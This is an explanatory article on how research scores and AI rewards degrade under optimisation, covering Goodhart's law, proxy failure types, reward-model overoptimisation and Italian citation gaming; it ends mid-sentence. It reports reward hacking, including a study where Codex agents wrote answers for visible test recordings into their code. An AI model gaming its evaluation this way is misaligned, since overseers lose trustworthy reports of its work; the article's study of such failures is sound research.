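# Whether automatic metrics can score open-ended research without being gamed

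## What a research score stands in for

A research score is a number or grade meant to show how good a piece of research is, or how good the person or institution behind it is. The best known is the citation count, the number of later papers that refer to a paper. Referees also grade manuscripts, national panels rate the output of universities, and AI laboratories score each attempt an AI system makes at a research task. Universities use scores to hire and promote, funders to award grants, journals and conferences to choose papers, and AI laboratories to train and compare systems that do research. It is an open question whether an automatic score still reflects the quality of research once people and programs try to raise it.

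Careers already depend heavily on such numbers. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (Thelwall and Yang, 2025) cites a 2024 Springer Nature survey in which 3,827 researchers described how their work is assessed. Sixteen percent said they were assessed entirely by numerical indicators, and another 39 percent said they were assessed mainly by them. Only 2 percent reported purely qualitative assessment. These shares may describe only a subset of respondents, since the survey had 6,623 in all, according to *The State of Research Assessment [full survey data]* (2025).

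Evaluating research without automatic metrics takes a lot of expert time. In the United Kingdom's 2021 Research Excellence Framework (REF), 34 panels, mostly professors and other senior researchers, spent a year grading the output of 157 institutions on a four-point scale from "nationally relevant" to "world leading". Norway explicitly bases its national system on metrics, and Italy combines metrics with expert review (Traag, 2022, *Citation models and research evaluation*).

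### Quality and its proxies

Researchers largely agree, in general terms, on what makes research good. In *Co-existing Notions of Research Quality*, Langfeldt, Nedeva and colleagues (2019) drew on half a century of writing on the subject and found the same attributes recurring: originality, plausibility (often called rigour) and value to science or society (often called significance). The meanings of these terms vary by field. Experimental scientists care whether a result replicates, engineers sometimes count successful use in industry as a sign of reliability, and humanities scholars look for thorough argument.

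Nobody can observe these attributes directly in a finished paper. Rigour depends partly on care that leaves no trace in the text, and significance depends on what other people later do with the work. Traag calls the fact that quality is "unobservable" the fundamental problem of research evaluation. Evaluators therefore use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for quality. In Traag's causal account, a variable is an indicator of quality if quality affects it, and a biased indicator if something irrelevant to quality affects it too. Good work may attract citations, but so may a famous journal or a prestigious department, and evaluators cannot separate these causes from the citation count alone.

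Nobody can check a proxy against quality itself, only against another proxy. If citation counts agree with expert reviewers' judgements, both may reflect quality, or both may reflect the journal's prestige. Thelwall and Yang faced an extreme version of this problem when testing ChatGPT's quality scores for 96,800 articles submitted to the REF. The REF had destroyed its grades for individual articles as a matter of policy and published only the distribution of grades for each submission, roughly a university department. So they compared ChatGPT's score for each article with its department's average grade, which is a proxy for the panel's grade of the article, itself a proxy for the article's quality.

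Researchers also disagree somewhat about whether the proxies stand in for a single thing. Traag's diagrams show quality as one hidden variable, though he allows that it may have several dimensions. Langfeldt and colleagues argue that quality is not a single thing, because research fields and policy bodies form their own notions of it, which can conflict. Thelwall and Yang concede that an article may have no "true score" on which almost all experts would agree. Building a better proxy is a measurement problem if quality is one hidden quantity, but if it is several things that can vary separately, whoever designs a single score is also deciding how much each of them counts.

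Proxies persist because many decision-makers cannot judge the research itself. Langfeldt and colleagues contrast specialists, who can assess papers in their own field, with what they call "knowledgeable lay groups": administrators, policy staff, funding officers, and researchers from other fields. These groups have to compare work in fields as different as chemistry and history, and they tend to rely on signs such as the journal's reputation.

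### Work with and without an answer key

Some research can be checked directly. When a mathematician writes a proof in a formal language, a program can check whether every step follows from the ones before it. There is then no need for a proxy for correctness, and a well-known co-author doesn't affect the result. The check doesn't establish whether the theorem was worth proving or whether the formal statement captures what the mathematician meant.

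Open-ended research has no answer key, and part of the work is deciding which question is worth asking and what would count as success. A laboratory with money for one project may have to choose between measuring a known effect more precisely and looking for an effect that may not exist, with no reference answer to check the choice against. The studies that Langfeldt and colleagues review find originality in the choice of topic and approach as well as in data, methods and findings. A score that compares only the final result with a fixed target therefore misses part of what makes the research good.

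Most projects are only partly measurable. Anyone can time a faster algorithm, but there is no such measure for the judgement that this computation was the one worth speeding up.

### What a fair score would need

A single score could fairly settle decisions about open-ended research only if it tracked quality, arrived in time for the decision, treated unusual work no worse than ordinary work, and kept working once people were rewarded for raising it.

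How well a score tracks quality depends on the level at which someone uses it. Traag reports that published correlations between citation metrics and expert review run from about 0.3 for individual papers to 0.97 for whole universities. The university figure is high in large part because it compares totals, and a large university has more papers, so it has more that are highly cited and more that are highly rated. A ministry dividing money among universities and a committee comparing two job candidates therefore need different evidence that a score works. A score may also track only part of quality. According to *Do bibliometrics introduce gender, institutional or interdisciplinary biases into research evaluations?* (2022), citations probably reflect significance most, and it is unclear whether they indicate rigour or originality well.

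Some scores that might otherwise be informative come too late to use. Citations take several years to accumulate, and a hiring committee often has to judge someone whose papers are newer than that. Traag points out that such a person's raw citation indicator can easily be zero, or extremely high because one early paper happened to attract many citations. Neither number predicts later work well.

Standards of quality can conflict, which complicates the requirement about unusual work. Langfeldt and colleagues still use Michael Polanyi's 1962 standards of scientific merit as a starting point. These include plausibility, which meant rejecting conclusions that "appear to be unsound in light of current scientific knowledge", and originality, which meant the unexpectedness of a discovery. A sufficiently unexpected discovery may well look unsound at first. Other valuable work leaves little evidence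 on which to base a score. Thelwall and Yang give the example of a study that disproves earlier findings and so ends a line of enquiry, leaving less later work to cite it. Fairness means that strange and conventional work of equal quality should, on average, get equal scores. It doesn't require leniency towards strange work, since plenty of strange ideas are wrong.

Gaming means raising a score without a matching gain in the quality it stands for. It need not involve fraud, since a researcher breaks no rule by dropping a risky question for a safe one that will please referees. A score can track quality well and still fail badly once people try to raise it, because the evidence that it tracks quality usually comes from a time when nobody had much reason to try. Suppose careful papers tend to have long appendices. A journal could find a real correlation between length and rigour, start accepting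 papers on that basis, and soon receive long appendices from careful and careless researchers alike.

*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives a similar example from outside research. Sales of wedding rings in April predict weddings in June, and perhaps births a year or so later, but only while couples keep the custom of buying rings. A government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would be disappointed, since couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying.

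A score can also appear to fail when nobody has gamed it. If a funder keeps only the highest scorers, the remaining researchers are closer in quality, so noise accounts for more of the differences among their scores. Traag explains that the correlation between score and quality within that group then drops, even though the selection raised average quality. A weakening correlation is therefore not enough to show that people have learned to game the score.

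### Where the worry came from

Concern about research metrics goes back at least to Jerome Ravetz's 1971 book *Scientific Knowledge and Its Social Problems*. *What is science's crisis really about?* (Saltelli and Funtowicz, 2017) summarises his argument that small scientific communities kept up their standards through personal acquaintance. Ravetz expected that large, industrialised science would replace this with supposedly objective metrics of each member's worth, and that the quality of the work would suffer. In 2016 he wrote of scientific methods for governing science that "any such system can be gamed".

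The psychologist Donald Campbell formulated what is now called Campbell's law while studying how governments evaluate social programmes. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) argues that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. Applied to research, this distortion means that a bad score can change which studies people carry out, as well as misreport the ones they have done.

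Campbell's clearest case came from schools in Texarkana, which hired outside contractors to teach children who had fallen behind and tied payment to each pupil's gain on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. When an outside evaluator uncovered this, the contractors replied that they had met the agreed goal of improving scores on that one test. Campbell thought achievement tests could be good indicators of learning under ordinary teaching, but not when the score became the goal.

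Another comparison, from Chicago, bears more directly on cause. People trusted the census more than the vote count, even though the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few. Campbell argued that votes decided jobs, money and power, while officials had until recently made little use of census figures, so nobody had much reason to falsify them. He admitted that the evidence for the law was "predominantly anecdotal".

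The economist Charles Goodhart, a longtime adviser at the Bank of England, reached a similar conclusion from monetary policy. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted on a central-banking blog, describes the background. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to set targets for the money supply. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with incomes and inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, partly because of the oil shock and other upheavals, but the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. Some worsening was likely anyway, since a measure picked for its past steadiness probably owes part of that steadiness to luck. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure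 is placed upon it for control ...".

Goodhart meant his law as a humorous aside, based on "limited empirical observation" and no deeper analysis. The account adds that the authorities who set a target also want to show success, so they may ignore manipulation they notice. Later retellings often omit this point. A university whose ranking rises because its staff have learned to collect citations has little reason to investigate.

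The wording that most people now quote comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's essay on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern was restating a line that Keith Hoskin had published a year earlier. Her wording is more absolute than Goodhart's, which described only a tendency. Neither version can be used to predict how fast or how far a particular score will degrade. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes at least four mechanisms that cause the degradation.

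### When a program does the research

For most of this history the people under pressure were scientists, teachers and officials, but AI systems now produce research too. Most of these systems are built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next and then adapted to follow instructions. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a search engine or a computer for running code, so it can carry out long tasks in many steps. A research agent proposes ideas, runs experiments and reports the results with little human direction.

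Developers often improve such systems by reinforcement learning. The system attempts a task many times, a program or a person gives each attempt a numerical score called the reward, and training makes high-reward behaviour more likely. Reward hacking is a form of gaming in which an AI system trained or instructed to maximise a score raises it without doing the task any better. The Texarkana contractors' defence would fit many such cases, since the system has done what the reward measured.

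Research by AI makes automatic scoring both more attractive and more dangerous. An agent can produce papers far faster than experts can read them, and a national review on the scale of the REF takes a year even for work written by people. Language models can also do the scoring. Thelwall and Yang point out that a user can ask one directly about a paper's rigour, originality and significance on the day it appears. But the same score can also serve as a reward in training, where the pressure to game it is much greater. A scientist writes a few papers a year and usually has reasons to do them well that no metric records, such as curiosity or the opinion of close colleagues. Ravetz expected metrics to displace these restraints. Reinforcement learning has them only to the extent that a developer has managed to write them into the reward.

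## Why pressure on a score separates it from quality

A score can diverge from quality even when everyone is honest. A funder that ranks a thousand applications and pays for the top one is selecting partly for luck with reviewers. Other failures begin only when someone acts on the score, as when a researcher learns what reviewers reward. Manheim and Garrabrant sort the failures into four kinds by what breaks the link between the score and the goal. The damage they do depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how hard people or programs search for whatever raises the score.

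### Four ways a proxy fails

Regressional failure comes from noise. Any imperfect score is quality plus an error, so choosing the papers with the highest scores also means choosing papers whose errors raised their scores. The top-ranked paper at a conference is probably good, but it probably also had generous referees. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental failure, because no inexact metric can avoid it.

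Extremal failure occurs when selecting for a high score picks papers unlike the ones from which people learned that the score works. The learned rule may have been too simple all along, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve, or the process itself may change past a certain point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. Robustness checks, which rerun an analysis with slightly different choices, could fail this way. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, cites a formal model in which AI makes analyses so easy to run that economists would need about 7,000 checks per paper, rather than roughly 50, to keep the rate of false discoveries the same. An editor may have learned from ordinary papers that more checks mean more care, but that experience is a poor guide to a paper with thousands of checks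 that a program ran overnight.

Causal failure happens only when someone intervenes, like the journal that starts accepting papers for their long appendices. Preregistration, publishing the analysis plan before seeing the data, could lose its value as a sign of care in the same way if a journal required it of everyone. Even if the journal was right that careful researchers preregistered more often, its rule would change why people file plans.

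Adversarial failure occurs when people with their own aims exploit a metric that someone else relies on, or respond to a reward that the metric's owner has offered. As an example of a reward that backfired, Manheim and Garrabrant give the (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. In research, authors can agree to cite one another, and Italy gave them a reason to do so when it tied promotion to citation counts. Such people use the other mechanisms by adding to the error in a score, pushing it into an unfamiliar range, or setting it directly.

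How a score can be fixed depends on the type of failure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats regressional failure as the easiest to correct, because anyone who knows roughly how noisy a score is can discount it with Bayes' rule. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate, since it involves a sharp change that may not appear in ordinary data.

### Picking the best of a thousand papers

In a simple numerical example of regressional failure, each paper's score equals its quality plus an independent error. Quality and error both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An average paper then has quality 0, and a paper of quality 2 is better than about 98 percent of the others.

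The best of 1,000 papers has an expected quality of about 3.2, which is the average maximum of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution. Scores are more spread out than quality because they also contain the error. Their standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41, so the top score is about 4.6 on average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the expected quality behind a score as the score times the fraction of its variance that comes from quality. That fraction is one half here, so the paper with the top score has an expected quality of about 2.3.

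| Papers in the pool | Expected top score | Expected quality of the top scorer | Expected quality of the best paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

As the pool grows, the winner's quality keeps rising, but the gap between its score and its quality also grows, from 1.1 to 3.4. The winner's expected quality is 71 percent of the best paper's at every pool size, which matches the correlation of 0.71 between score and quality. With a weaker proxy, the winner's expected quality falls in proportion to the correlation. At a correlation of 0.3, the figure Traag reports for citations against expert review of individual papers, the highest-scoring paper in a pool of a thousand would have an expected quality of only about 1.0.

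Halving every score would make the estimates accurate on average without changing the ranking. But when some scores are noisier than others, they need a larger discount, which can change the ranking. A paper that scores 4 with an error variance of 3 has an expected quality of 1, while a paper that scores 3 with an error variance of 0.25 has an expected quality of 2.4. A committee that ranks by raw score would therefore choose the paper with the lower expected quality.

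Under these assumptions, the correlation between score and quality among the very top papers also shrinks towards zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that it shrinks extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the result to errors that depend on quality, provided error and quality are jointly normal. They call it "benign" when quality keeps rising as the correlation fades. Traag describes this same fading correlation among a funder's highest scorers.

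### When a few errors are enormous

The reassuring part of that example depends on the errors following a bell curve, which makes very large ones extremely rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve, so the largest error in a big pool can dwarf everything else.

Selecting harder on a score can lower the quality of what is chosen, even when the score is exact for nearly every paper. Suppose, as a crude model, that the score equals quality for 99 papers in 100, and the remaining paper receives a windfall of ten to a thousand points unrelated to its quality. The windfall might come from a viral news story, or from a coding mistake that makes an effect look huge. A pool of 1,000 papers contains about ten windfalls, and the top scorer is almost always the paper with the largest one. Its expected quality is therefore about 0,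 the same as that of a paper picked at random from the whole pool. If a funder instead picked at random from the top hundred, the expected quality would be about 1.6, because about ninety of those papers have no windfall and their average quality is 1.8.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse the same reversal with smooth distributions. In one case, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error follows a heavy-tailed power law. They set the error's standard deviation at 1/256 of quality's, so the overall correlation between score and quality is above 0.9999. As the cutoff rises, the expected quality of the papers above it climbs, then drops sharply to the average of the unselected pool. The correlation among top scorers also turns negative. A paper needs a huge error to clear a very high cutoff, and a weak paper needs a slightly larger one than a strong paper does. Under a power law, the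 larger the error needed, the more the actual error tends to exceed it, so the weak papers that clear the cutoff tend to score higher than the strong ones.

They call this negative correlation the strong form of Goodhart's law, because further selection does harm. In the weak form, further selection is merely useless. They use the heavy-tailed case to derive a rough limit on how selective to be. With a correlation of 0.9 between score and quality, it becomes risky to select fewer than the top 49 percent. With 0.99 the limit is 14 percent, and selecting the top 1 percent safely takes a correlation of 0.99995. By the same formula, a grant scheme that funds one application in ten would need about 0.995. Normally distributed errors have no such limit, so these figures apply to heavy-tailed errors and are not a general rule.

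Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove two more general results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, both for errors that are independent of quality. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than quality's, the expected quality of items above the cutoff approaches the average for unselected items as the cutoff rises. If the error's tail is lighter than exponential and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without bound.

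They find a related problem in the training of language models. Developers often train a language model on scores from a reward model, which is itself trained to predict human judgements. To stop the language model from exploiting errors in those scores, developers penalise it for moving away from its original behaviour. The penalty usually depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. When the reward model's error is heavy-tailed, the language model can in principle get an enormous average reward at almost no penalty by very occasionally producing an output that is scored far too highly, even if the rest of its behaviour does not improve.

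It is unclear whether the errors in research scores are light-tailed or heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues found that rewards from two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests light-tailed errors. Citation counts have a long tail, but it may come from quality as well as error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if quality has a heavier tail than error, the correlation between score and quality among top scorers approaches 1, so extreme scores become excellent evidence of quality. In one of their examples, quality and error both follow power laws and error has a much heavier tail, yet selecting for high scores became harmful only at around the top one in four million. If a few papers really are worth thousands of ordinary ones, a very high citation count may be more trustworthy than the bounded-quality example suggests.

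The argument so far assumes that errors are independent of quality. When they aren't, light tails offer less protection. Kwa and colleagues imagine a score that is exactly right for very good and very bad items but noisy for middling ones. Reviewers might well behave like this, agreeing about brilliant and hopeless papers but disagreeing about the rest. A high enough cutoff then admits almost only middling papers with lucky reviews. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit of expected quality at 0. From their numbers it should be 1, the top of the middling range, but excellent papers still lose out.) Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which larger errors go with lower quality, and quality falls to its minimum as selection gets stricter. A lighter error tail makes quality fall faster in this case, the opposite of what the independent case would suggest.

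### Effort moves to what the score covers

Scores are used to select among existing papers, but they also change what researchers do. The standard economic account of this change comes from Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who proved in 1991 that people with several tasks shift effort from the tasks that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure.

Suppose a researcher has ten units of effort to divide between robustness checks, *a*, and theory, *b*, and the quality of the paper is 2√*a* + √*b*. The square roots represent diminishing returns, so the tenth unit of checking adds less than the first. The best division is *a* = 8 and *b* = 2, which gives a quality of 7.07. If a journal scores only the checks, the score is 2√*a*, or 5.66 at the best division. A researcher who moves all ten units into checks raises the score by 12 percent, to 6.32, but lowers the quality by 11 percent,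 also to 6.32, because theory now contributes nothing.

Hullman applies this argument to automated review. She expects that rewarding preregistration, replicability and robustness will draw effort away from better theory, from external validity (whether a finding holds outside the study), and from working out which quantity a study should estimate. She bases this on the incentives rather than on a measured shift in effort. The shift could happen even if no one cheats and every robustness check is sound.

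Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the same model to AI agents. In their version, a parameter λ, between 0 and 1, describes how much the evaluation, rather than the goal itself, drives the agent's behaviour. They prove that if an evaluation omits some qualities and λ is above 0, the overall result is always worse than the ideal. Under the same conditions, the agent never puts more than the ideal effort into an omitted quality, and puts in strictly less when every quality gets some effort.

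The size of the loss depends heavily on λ. In the journal example, if the score and the researcher give checks the same weight, λ = 0.5 leads to 9.4 units of checking and 0.6 of theory. Quality is then 6.90, only about 2 percent below the ideal. It falls to 6.47 at λ = 0.9 and 6.32 at λ = 1. A moderate concern for the work itself therefore removes most of the loss, at least with these returns to effort. A score that would badly distort the research of a system trained only on that score may do fairly little harm to the research of a scientist with ordinary curiosity.

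Wang and Huang describe their result as showing that reward hacking is a structural equilibrium. This is true within their model but easy to read too much into, because they compare the outcome with an ideal use of the same total effort, not with what would happen without a score. Suppose that without a score the researcher would have put in only four units of effort, divided in the best way, and quality would have been 4.47. If a score gets the researcher to put in all ten units, quality rises to 6.32, even though all ten go into checking. In this example, the flawed score improves quality whenever the researcher would otherwise have put in fewer than eight units.

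The model also assumes that each quality takes separate effort. But work on a measured quality can improve an unmeasured one. For instance, robustness checks may expose a flaw in the theory. Wang and Huang acknowledge that this effect weakens the distortion without removing it.

They are less convincing when they argue that a single holistic grade loses the most information because it combines every quality into one number. In their own model, a single number that weighted every quality correctly would cause no distortion, since maximising it would mean maximising the goal. The distortion comes from leaving qualities out or weighting them wrongly. In practice, nobody knows the right weights for research, and Langfeldt and colleagues would doubt that a single set exists.

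A second theorem concerns agents with many tools, such as search engines, simulators and code libraries. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Wang and Huang assume that a fixed share of these pairs each add a new way for the work to go wrong. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the fraction of qualities that the evaluation covers shrinks towards zero. They conclude that the distortion must worsen, but this follows only if the uncovered interactions matter, and many may be trivial. The theory predicts that the same model should do worse on unmeasured qualities when it has more tools, which Wang and Huang leave to future work to test.

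### Which proxies are impossible to hack

Reinforcement learning can optimize a reward very hard, which raises the question of whether any proxy is safe under unlimited pressure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions, possibly at random. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if switching from some policy to another raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

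Their main theorem applies when the agent can choose from a continuous range of policies, so that slight changes of probability in every direction are possible. In that case, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank all the policies identically, or if at least one gives every policy the same value and so offers no guidance. Every useful simplification of the true reward is therefore hackable under this condition.

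Their paper illustrates the idea with a robot that cleans three rooms, and a research project can work the same way. The project might have three parts, data collection, analysis and theory, each worth one point, while the proxy counts only data and analysis. If the agent must either do each part or skip it, this proxy is unhackable. Any change that raises the proxy adds at least one point of true value from data and analysis, and skipping theory loses at most one, so the total never falls. A proxy that counts only data collection is hackable, because it ranks data alone above analysis and theory together, which are worth twice as much.

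The two-part proxy is safe when the agent must either do each part or skip it, but it becomes hackable when the agent can do each part with some probability. For example, if the agent always does theory and does each of the other parts half the time, the proxy is 1 and the true value is 2. If it then drops theory and raises data collection to 60 percent, the proxy rises to 1.1 while the true value falls to 1.1. The general proof is similar. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation, so each reward function defines a direction of improvement. Unless two reward functions have the same direction, some small change in the agent's behavior raises expected reward under one and lowers it under the other.

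Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a finite list of policies, every true reward has at least one informative proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a minor missing condition to that theorem, excluding lists whose policies differ along only a single line. The paper also extends the analysis to world models, the simulations in which some agents plan or test their actions. It proves that on large policy sets, any simulation that is informative but not perfectly faithful in its ranking of policies will misorder some pair. For finite lists, the conditions that guarantee an unhackable proxy do not guarantee a safe simulation. An agent that develops ideas in a simulator can therefore exploit its errors even when the reward is correct.

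These theorems cover what could happen under any possible change of policy. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because it counts tiny losses and policy changes that no training process would make. They also stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. They cite Pan and colleagues, who hand-built imperfect rewards for nine settings and saw hacking in five.

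A more practical definition compares the result with the starting point. For a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a base policy, *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts optimisation as hacking only if it leaves the true reward lower than it was under that policy. By this standard, a research agent that improves, but by less than its score suggests, has not hacked the metric. The standard is also achievable, since *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its method produces a reward that is not hackable in this sense.

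### How true reward rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues made the best-known early measurements of over-optimisation in 2022, using models from the GPT-3 family. Having people judge every output would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this "gold" model, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

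"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" tested two ways of optimizing a model's answers against a proxy score. In best-of-*n* sampling, the model writes *n* answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. In reinforcement learning, the model itself is trained to raise the proxy score. Under both methods, the gold score, which stood in for true quality, rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Short formulas fit these curves. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score under best-of-*n* sampling is *d*(α − β*d*), where α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The formula was fitted to data with *n* up to 1,000 and correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000.

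Proxies with more parameters and training data let the gold score rise further before it declined. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more. A KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance from the initial model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on training settings.

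Regressional failure with normal errors cannot explain the decline, because it only slows the improvement, as in the example of the thousand papers. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal failure. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could. The gold model also stood in for people, so the experiment does not measure any gap between what human judges prefer and what is good.

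Later work has changed the explanation more than the basic pattern. Kwa and colleagues noted in 2024 that optimizing a score should not reduce quality if the score's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. The open reward models they tested looked light-tailed. They think quality most likely declines because the errors are not independent, since outputs that a reward model overrates tend to have features that people dislike. If so, a score's errors must be small on average and must not favour bad work.

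By 2026 researchers were also seeing agents exploit scores in ordinary engineering work. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex a real task from a Quran memorisation app. The agents had to write a program to identify the verses in a noisy speech transcript and split it by verse. Each agent worked alone for up to an hour or 30 experiments, keeping any change that lowered its error score on a fixed set of recordings. In this first study the agents could see the test cases. Codex reached an average error score of 0.007, against 0.078 for Claude Code, but much of its advantage came from writing the answers to particular recordings into its program. All three Codex runs did this, leaving 19 to 41 verse numbers in the final code, while none of the Claude Code runs did.

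### When optimising a flawed score still does good

In a second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues made four changes at once. They added a held-out test, using data kept from the agents to check only the final result, told the agents that the test existed, removed the expected answers from the failure reports, and isolated the runs from one another. The memorisation stopped. On the held-out recordings, Codex's programs did better than Claude Code's on the main measures, with an average error of 0.085 against 0.121, but did worse on one recording that they should have rejected because it was not recitation. Because all four changes were made together, the study does not show which of them mattered.

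Every agent's program matched or beat the system that engineers had built by hand over several months. The best program had roughly a tenth of that system's error and now runs in the app. The score was still an imperfect proxy for what users need, and the agents still only searched for ways to improve it. The search produced better programs because most of the easy ways to improve the score also improved the program, and because the agents could no longer see the answers.

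In theory, optimising a flawed score can still improve quality. Selecting for higher scores keeps helping when the score's errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, and the score can also prompt effort that nobody would otherwise have made. Even in the curves that Gao and colleagues measured, moderate optimisation brought real gains before the decline began. Limiting the score's range can also help, because it prevents any single error from being enormous. Kwa and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a trading program, which would have no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses if its reward were capped. Similarly, a funder that capped its scores would give a sound, useful paper the same score as one that founds a field.

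In open-ended research, it is hard to know when to stop optimizing against a score. Gao and colleagues had a gold score, so they could see when it began to fall, and Askarbekuly and colleagues had reviewed transcripts with known answers. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, treats the true quality of research as impossible to compute in practice, and the evaluator as the part of a research agent most exposed to gaming. A laboratory can hold back test data for the parts of a project that have known answers, but it has no comparable data on whether the question was worth asking, so the quality of its questions could decline unnoticed while the score continued to rise.

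## Citation counts as a target

Researchers have been responding to citation counts for decades, far longer than AI systems have been trained on rewards. But their record is harder to interpret because there is no gold score to compare with citation counts, so the evidence is indirect, such as who cites whom, who wins prizes and how many papers people write.

### From reference lists to scores

Databases such as Web of Science, Scopus and Google Scholar count citations by matching the references in each paper they cover to earlier works, so a paper's count depends on what the database covers. In *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation* (2021), Koltun and Hafner looked up the same 4,000 highly cited researchers in two databases. Google Scholar held 2.6 million of their publications, with 221 million citations, while Scopus held 1.3 million, with 102 million.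 Google Scholar's data was also noisier, and some of its records showed papers receiving citations before they came out.

Raw counts favour fields with many papers and long reference lists. A field-normalised count corrects for this by dividing a paper's citations by the average for papers of the same field, year and type. A biology paper with 30 citations in a field that averages 20 scores 1.5, while a mathematics paper with 6 citations in a field that averages 3 scores 2. The score still depends on how the field is defined. If the mathematics paper is assigned to a busy subfield that averages 6, its score drops to 1.

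The journal impact factor is an average for a whole journal. The 2025 figure is the number of citations the journal received that year to anything it published in 2023 and 2024, divided by the number of research articles and reviews it published in those two years. This average is a poor guide to any single paper because citations are so unevenly spread. If one of a journal's ten papers has 91 citations and the others have 1 each, the average is 10. An evaluator who credits every author with that average overrates nine of the papers tenfold and badly underrates the other.

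The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the h-index in 2005 to summarize a researcher's record in one number. It is the largest number *h* such that *h* of the person's papers have at least *h* citations each. Suppose a researcher's seven papers have 50, 18, 9, 6, 5, 3 and 1 citations. The fifth paper has 5 citations but the sixth has only 3, so the h-index is 5. It would still be 5 if the top paper had 5,000 citations. *How good is the h-index?* (Borji, 2025) lists an h-index of 13 for John Nash, whose equilibrium concept is basic to game theory, and 241 for the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, though only as illustrations.

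The same insensitivity makes the index easy to raise. The author in the example needs four more citations to reach 6, one to the fifth paper and three to the sixth. The author could supply all four by citing those papers in three new ones.

### What a citation shows

Authors may cite a paper because their work depends on it, but they also cite papers to criticise them, to fill out an introduction, or because a journal editor demanded references to the journal's own articles, a practice that Borji lists among the ways to inflate an index. A low count is even harder to interpret, since some important papers go almost uncited for years.

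A reader's comment under Retraction Watch's *Math is back as Clarivate boosts integrity markers* (2025) gives an example of a high citation count that may mean little. A 2014 paper proposed a new definition of the fractional derivative, which extends ordinary differentiation to non-integer orders. For any differentiable function, the new derivative is the ordinary derivative multiplied by a power of the variable, and the commenter objects that the paper largely paraphrases basic calculus. Web of Science had counted 2,831 citations to it by January 2026. Some of those may be criticisms, but the total doesn't separate them from other citations.

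### Italy's promotion rules

Italy is probably the clearest case of a whole country's researchers adapting to citation-based rules. A 2010 law reorganised its universities and created a national evaluation agency, ANVUR. Anyone who wanted a post as associate or full professor then needed a national qualification, the habilitation. In the sciences and engineering, candidates had to pass a threshold on at least two of three measures: journal articles, citations and the h-index. ANVUR at first set each threshold at the median for professors already at the rank they sought.

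A committee of five then made the final decision, and its members had to pass thresholds of their own. The citation figures included self-citations, so candidates could raise them by citing themselves. In the humanities and social sciences, the three indicators counted publications, not citations. A separate national research assessment, begun in 2011, also graded articles largely with citation-based algorithms.

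In 2019 Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich, in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, looked for a response at the national level. Their reason for working at that scale was that a citation club, a group whose members cite one another to raise their scores, is hard to detect from individual records. Each member's rate of self-citation can look perfectly normal. If the members work in one country, however, their exchange raises the share of that country's citations that come from home. Baccini and colleagues call this share inwardness:

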